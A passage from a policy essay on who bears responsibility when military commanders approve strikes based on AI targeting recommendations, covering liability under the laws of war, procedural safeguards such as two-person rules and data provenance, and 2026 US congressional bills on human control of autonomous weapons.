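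One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to take over, and they did not realize the aircraft was stalling. They made serious mistakes, but public accounts that focused on those mistakes paid less attention to how automation had shaped the pilots' training and task. Elish studied only a few accident histories, so she can show how blame can shift but not how often it does.

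Filler sees a similar danger in armed forces. Senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes accountability down to operators who had no practical ability to intervene. The colonel with only a map and a score is in that position if her superiors chose the software, withheld the test results and told her to clear the list by noon. The approval is in her name, and her superiors may be named only in a purchasing file.

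The strikes described earlier fit this pattern only partly. The Pentagon has not named anyone responsible for the Minab strike, and the prosecutor cleared the officer who ordered the Kunduz tanker strike. Secrecy and the need to prove intent often mean that nobody takes the blame in public.

### Ninety seconds on a partner's data

The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander in a coalition operation who receives a targeting recommendation at 02:47. A partner country supplied the software, and its intelligence staff spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The confidence score is 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not specify what standard the commander must meet.

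In that story the strike goes well. Suppose instead that the colonel is in command and the missile kills a baker and his family, because the phone the partner was tracking had changed hands three days earlier. The partner's testers knew the software was slow to lower its scores after such a change, but their report was secret and the colonel's country never received it.

| Who | What would make them responsible | Likely result |
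|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Knowing that the people in the house were civilians | No war crime |
| Colonel | Knowing that they were civilians | No war crime, though the attack may have been unlawful |
| Her general | Failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he should have known of | No liability, because no subordinate committed a crime |
| Partner's testers | Knowingly helping people who intended a crime | No liability, because nobody intended one |
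| Colonel's state | Failing to do everything feasible to verify the target | Probably responsible if it never asked how the software fails |
| Partner state | Helping with an unlawful attack while knowing the circumstances | Possibly responsible, but the evidence is secret |

Whether the colonel acted reasonably depends on why she had only ninety seconds. If a rocket team seemed about to fire from the house, she could not have waited for a test report. If headquarters simply allotted ninety seconds to each target, she or her superiors could have allowed more time. The Cove suggests that the legal officer should ask whether the force has verified the target independently of the AI, and where the data came from. If the answers were "no" and "we don't know", and nobody was in immediate danger, it would be hard to call her approval reasonable.

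The general's position would be worse if two earlier strikes based on the same partner's data had gone wrong and the reports were at his headquarters. By analogy with List, he could not defend himself by saying he hadn't read them. He might face discipline or a charge under national law of neglecting his duty, but he could be liable under Article 28 only if one of his subordinates had committed a crime.

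The testers are the best case for Scharf and Bazzy's proposal, because they alone knew about the flaw. But they may have reported it properly and had no say in who received the report. The official who kept the flaw secret while the partner supplied the software to allies seems more to blame, but would also be hard to hold liable under present criminal law.

### What each of the five views has to accept

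People who believe the commander makes the decision promise that someone will answer for each strike. But they have to accept that a commander can order a strike that kills a family without committing a crime. Their promise therefore depends on discipline, dismissal and public inquiries, which armed forces largely control.

If the shooter is the one who decides, the person who decided to kill often has the best defence, because he knew the least. Giving a pilot the evidence behind a recommendation would make the decision more his own, but it would also expose him to prosecution if he ignored a warning in it, so some pilots may prefer not to see it.

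When the colonel and the crew must both consent to a strike, the knowledge a prosecutor needs to prove can be split between them, and each can say they relied on the other. Requiring a second consent may prevent some wrongful strikes but make the rest harder to prosecute, unless the force records what each person had to check.

Of the views on who decides, the view that officials decide in advance makes it hardest to hold the deciders responsible. Officials who set the threshold or accepted the partner's software may have shaped thousands of strikes, but they intended no crime and often commanded nobody who committed one. Supporters of this view must either accept that these officials will rarely face a court or argue for new laws.

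Some people argue that an approver who cannot check a target does not decide to strike it. They can still hold her responsible for approving the strike. The colonel could not choose between a rocket team and a baker's family, because she had no way to tell them apart on her screen. But she did choose to approve a strike without knowing which it would hit, and she can fairly be held responsible for that choice if she was free to refuse.

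## What should happen when a recommendation cannot be checked

An approver who cannot check a recommendation can hold fire, follow it, or pass the decision to someone who knows more. If her force has not made one of these the default, she has to choose under time pressure. The commander in The Cove's example had ninety seconds to judge a partner country's data. He improvised a procedure and thought about it for six months afterwards.

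### Three defaults

Holding fire is the right default for most planned strikes on buildings. Waiting usually delays the strike by a day, because the building will still be there, whereas nobody can undo a strike on the wrong one. Additional Protocol I supports this default. In case of doubt, it requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or a house has no military use. Britain added that the rule about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their troops.

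A presumption for cases of doubt helps only if someone has doubts, and the reviewers at Minab apparently had none. A force would therefore have to define in advance what counts as unchecked. The definition might include any building that nobody has compared with a recent picture and a public map in the past year. Holding fire is riskier, though, if the building contains missiles that the enemy is about to move.

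The case for following the recommendation is strongest when the target is an incoming missile. The air defence officer in the earlier example had eight or nine seconds, and if she holds fire when the system is right, the missile hits the base. If the missile is heading for empty desert, she can let it land. Before she relies on the system, testers must have measured how often it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, and the commander must have kept friendly aircraft and airliners away or restricted the system to objects too fast to be aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its computer when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and real missiles were rare.

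Referring the decision to someone else makes sense only if that person has different evidence and can answer in time. A general who sees the same map and score as the colonel is no better informed. Before the 2015 hospital strike, the gunship's crew took their doubts to a ground team that could not see the building. The other person may also not answer, so the military still has to specify what happens in that case.

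The lorry in the farmyard is a harder case than the building or the missile, because it may drive away and its crew may fire on the town tonight. The colonel's best course is to ask the drone crew for a closer look at the tubes. If the drone crew can't tell her anything, she should hold fire unless a launch seems imminent. Even without understanding the software, she can often judge whether waiting would get people killed, for instance by whether the men are pointing the tubes at the town or stacking them by a pump.

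### Attacking a target the machine rejects

Refusing to attack a lorry the software recommends needs different safeguards from attacking one it rejects, as the invented test of 1,000 vehicles shows. With the threshold at 0.8, the software recommended 64 vehicles, of which 45 carried rockets. Only 5 of the 936 vehicles it rejected carried rockets.

Suppose again that killing the farmers is five times as bad as letting a rocket team escape. The colonel should then attack only if a vehicle is at least five times as likely to be a rocket carrier as to be harmless. For a vehicle on the list, she needs a little more evidence, about twice as likely to appear with a rocket carrier as with a farm lorry. For a vehicle the software left out, the evidence must be more than 900 times as likely to appear with a rocket carrier. Watching it launch a rocket would be enough, but a glimpse of long tubes would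 not.

One person should be able to refuse a recommended target, but attacking a rejected target should require more than one person. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed a similar rule. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that would stop an armed robot from firing when an attack would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. It would take two people to override it.

The second person adds little if both people misunderstand the situation in the same way. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter, although their system had correctly recorded the climb, and another officer in the same room might well have agreed with them. Arkin's rule would protect people better if it required the second person to have evidence that the first lacked. It would also need an exception for self-defence, since a soldier under fire from a lorry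 already has enough evidence that it is hostile.

A force would also have to distinguish real rejections from gaps in the data. Software may leave a lorry off the list because it classified the vehicle as harmless or because no sensor detected it, and only the first is a reason to hold fire. The two-person rule is best suited to cases where software raises a specific warning. Maven can now flag signs that a building may be civilian, and a force could require two people to dismiss such a flag. This would add little work if the flags were rare, but if most were false alarms, the second person would probably start agreeing out of habit.

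### Showing where the data came from

One of the easiest reforms would be to show the approver where each piece of data came from and how old it is. The colonel might see that last night's footage is seven hours old, that the radio intercept came from a partner country and that the record of launch sites dates from three years ago. These details would help her ask a better question. Most of the work happens before anyone proposes a strike, so the reform need not delay the attack.

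Most of the work would fall to the people who keep the databases, who would have to add dates and sources to entries going back decades. Some fields would stay blank because the information is secret. A recent date can also mislead, because an analyst may glance at a new picture of a compound and confirm the old label without checking what the building is now. The display should therefore show what the analyst checked as well as when.

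The approver also needs to know what data the software was trained on. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, described one such problem in a 2026 policy paper. Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on pictures taken in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the US military tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022, it did not work well until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. An officer who saw only its confidence scores could not have known which images it had been trained on.

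ARI wants Congress to make suppliers hand over a "model card" before the Pentagon signs a contract. The card would describe the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the software performs worse, its known failures and the uses nobody has certified it for. If the card for the farmyard software listed irrigated land as untested, the colonel would know to examine the tubes closely. The testing would take time and money, and each update to the software could make the card wrong. To deal with updates, The Cove proposes that a change to a model should trigger a new legal review, but it does not specify how large the change must be.

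### Five procedures for a targeting team

The Cove's article offers five draft procedures and asks units to pick one to try before their next exercise. The table lists what each would add for the approver, along with its drawbacks or omissions.

| Procedure | What the approver gains | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reads out the target, score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | A reminder of where the recommendation came from | Several seconds, and no new evidence about the target |
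| Staff flag targets if the training data is suspect, a partner supplied it or the model has just changed | A warning | Extra records and reviews, but the flag does not stop the strike |
| A second authority must consent above a set level of risk | Another person who can refuse | A delay, up to a maximum that the unit sets |
| The legal officer asks five set questions | A prompt to look for evidence apart from the AI | Six seconds per question if the lawyer has only thirty |
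| The unit reviews strikes that began with an AI recommendation | Nothing before this strike, but better warnings before later ones | Staff time after each strike |

The lawyer's script is the most useful of these before a strike, because its first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not depend on the AI. Its last question is what the commander would ask if she had ten more seconds. If she can think of something worth asking, she should usually take the time to ask it.

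Under the rule about a second authority, each unit would specify that person's rank and role, but the article does not say what he or she should know. One suggested trigger for involving the second authority is the estimate of civilian harm. For the farmyard lorry, that estimate was close to zero because the staff who made it assumed that the two men were fighters. If the men are farmers, the mistake that puts them in danger also keeps the estimate too low to trigger the rule. A better trigger would be an identification that rests on a single source, or on several sources that all passed through the same program.

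With a maximum delay, commanders know in advance how long they might have to wait for a second opinion. The unit must still specify whether the attack goes ahead if the second officer hasn't responded when the time runs out. If it does, not answering the radio has the same effect as approving the strike, even if the officer was just busy.

### Written reasons and qualified operators

A force could also require approvers to write down why they approved each target. If the colonel must enter one fact about the lorry other than its score, she has to look for one, and investigators can later check whether she found it. At two minutes per target, a thousand targets would take about 33 hours, or a little over three hours each for ten approvers. That is feasible for a list prepared over several days, but impossible for an officer facing a missile.

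The record could easily turn into a stock phrase such as "meets criteria". A force should also make approving and refusing take the same amount of typing, so that neither is easier.

The Cove recommends that Australia's officer schools and staff colleges teach a course on authority over AI-derived targets, though it acknowledges that training changes even more slowly than doctrine. The West Point results suggest that training is worthwhile but do not show how much it helps, and a certificate of attendance would show even less. A force could instead qualify approvers by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many wrong and right recommendations each officer refuses. It would have to repeat the test after a major change to the software, because skill at spotting one version's errors may not carry over to the next. Officers who failed could not approve strikes, which would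 be the biggest problem in a war, when approvers are scarce.

### A five-second minimum

ARI's main proposal is for Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks with lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act immediately would be exempt.

ARI draws the figure from research on how quickly people understand a situation. It reports that people cannot form even a minimal picture in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of the studies it cites measured in a laboratory how fast drivers could grasp the traffic around an automated car. Unlike a driver, who can look up at the road, the colonel sees only a map and a score.

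The reported 20 seconds per name in Gaza is four times the five-second minimum that the rule sets. ARI accepts that operators need more than time, including training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. ARI also argues in its paper that when a Patriot engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. That argument is awkward for the rule, because it implies that a person with five seconds may not be deciding much.

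The rule's better feature is that it makes a person's approval the norm and requires anyone who wants to remove it to justify doing so. That matters for offensive drones, where a commander might otherwise switch to automatic attack for convenience. The drawback is delay, which grows with the number of drones each operator handles. If thirty drones find targets at once and one operator spends five seconds on each, the last decision comes after two and a half minutes. If a drone loses its radio link, no operator can approve its attack, so it would need a waiver. ARI calls this the strongest military case for autonomy, and also the case in which nobody can stop a mistake.

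### The military's worry about delay

Armed forces have good reason to dislike rules like these. A commander who finds and hits targets faster than the enemy does can destroy the enemy's rocket launchers before they fire. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the line "Speed wins" from Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 as a sign that the Pentagon puts speed above almost everything else.

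But the memo is mostly about how fast the department adopts AI, and slower adoption doesn't have to mean slower attacks. Testing software on irrigated land might delay its arrival by a month without slowing any attack. Dating the entries in a database might even save time, because the colonel would not have to call someone to ask how old a picture is. The worry about delay is strongest for rules that add steps, such as a second approver, while a target is moving or firing. It is weakest for a fixed building that has been on a list for years, because striking it is usually not urgent, though the campaign as a whole may be.

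### Congress in 2026

Oliverio reported that witnesses warned Congress on 16 September that human approval may not secure control. They were probably speaking at that day's hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and none representing the armed forces. The warning is a good test for the year's bills, several of which would require human judgement without saying what the person must be able to see.

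Until now, Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information, a pattern Basumallik and colleagues trace through three annual defence acts. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive. Those duties may help legislators notice a problem, but they don't help the colonel check a target.

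The case for going further than the directive is that it is only a policy. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive's key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. Several senators introduced bills in June. One was Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of Kelly's text in its draft of the annual defence bill, but drew mainly on another bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

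The committee's text would write the directive's standard and review process into law. Systems would need fail-safes that let people take manual control, and the Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure they work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The text would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

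The clause most likely to help the colonel requires "adequate monitoring data" for controllers. It could oblige the Pentagon to show her the footage behind the score, but basic status data, such as the drone's battery level, might also be enough to satisfy it. It is also unclear whether "controllers" includes an officer who approves attacks but does not operate any system.

The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly voted against it, citing its cost, a lack of transparency and Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran. They write that his provision would block the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain". That seems too strong, because the bill keeps the directive's standard, which a commander can meet without approving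 each attack. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's existing waivers.

The House draft would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year to add to its policy a way to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The draft covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, which seems broad enough to include software that plans strikes or proposes targets. That would be a real improvement on the directive, which does not cover the farmyard software. But identifying the colonel as responsible for the strike would not help her find out what is in the lorry.

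In July a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a separate bill on human oversight of AI weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes Representative Don Beyer, who backs the bill, as saying that no machine should have the power to "decide to kill a human being on its own". The farmyard software already meets that principle because the colonel approves the attack and the pilot fires, but a headquarters where she approves forty targets in an hour without opening a file would meet it too. Axios expected that any limits would most likely be set in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

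The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of that bill on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The research and testing part of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships but has no section on human judgement in the use of force. The Senate committee had not put its rules in that part of its own bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), either, so their absence there does not show that negotiators dropped them.
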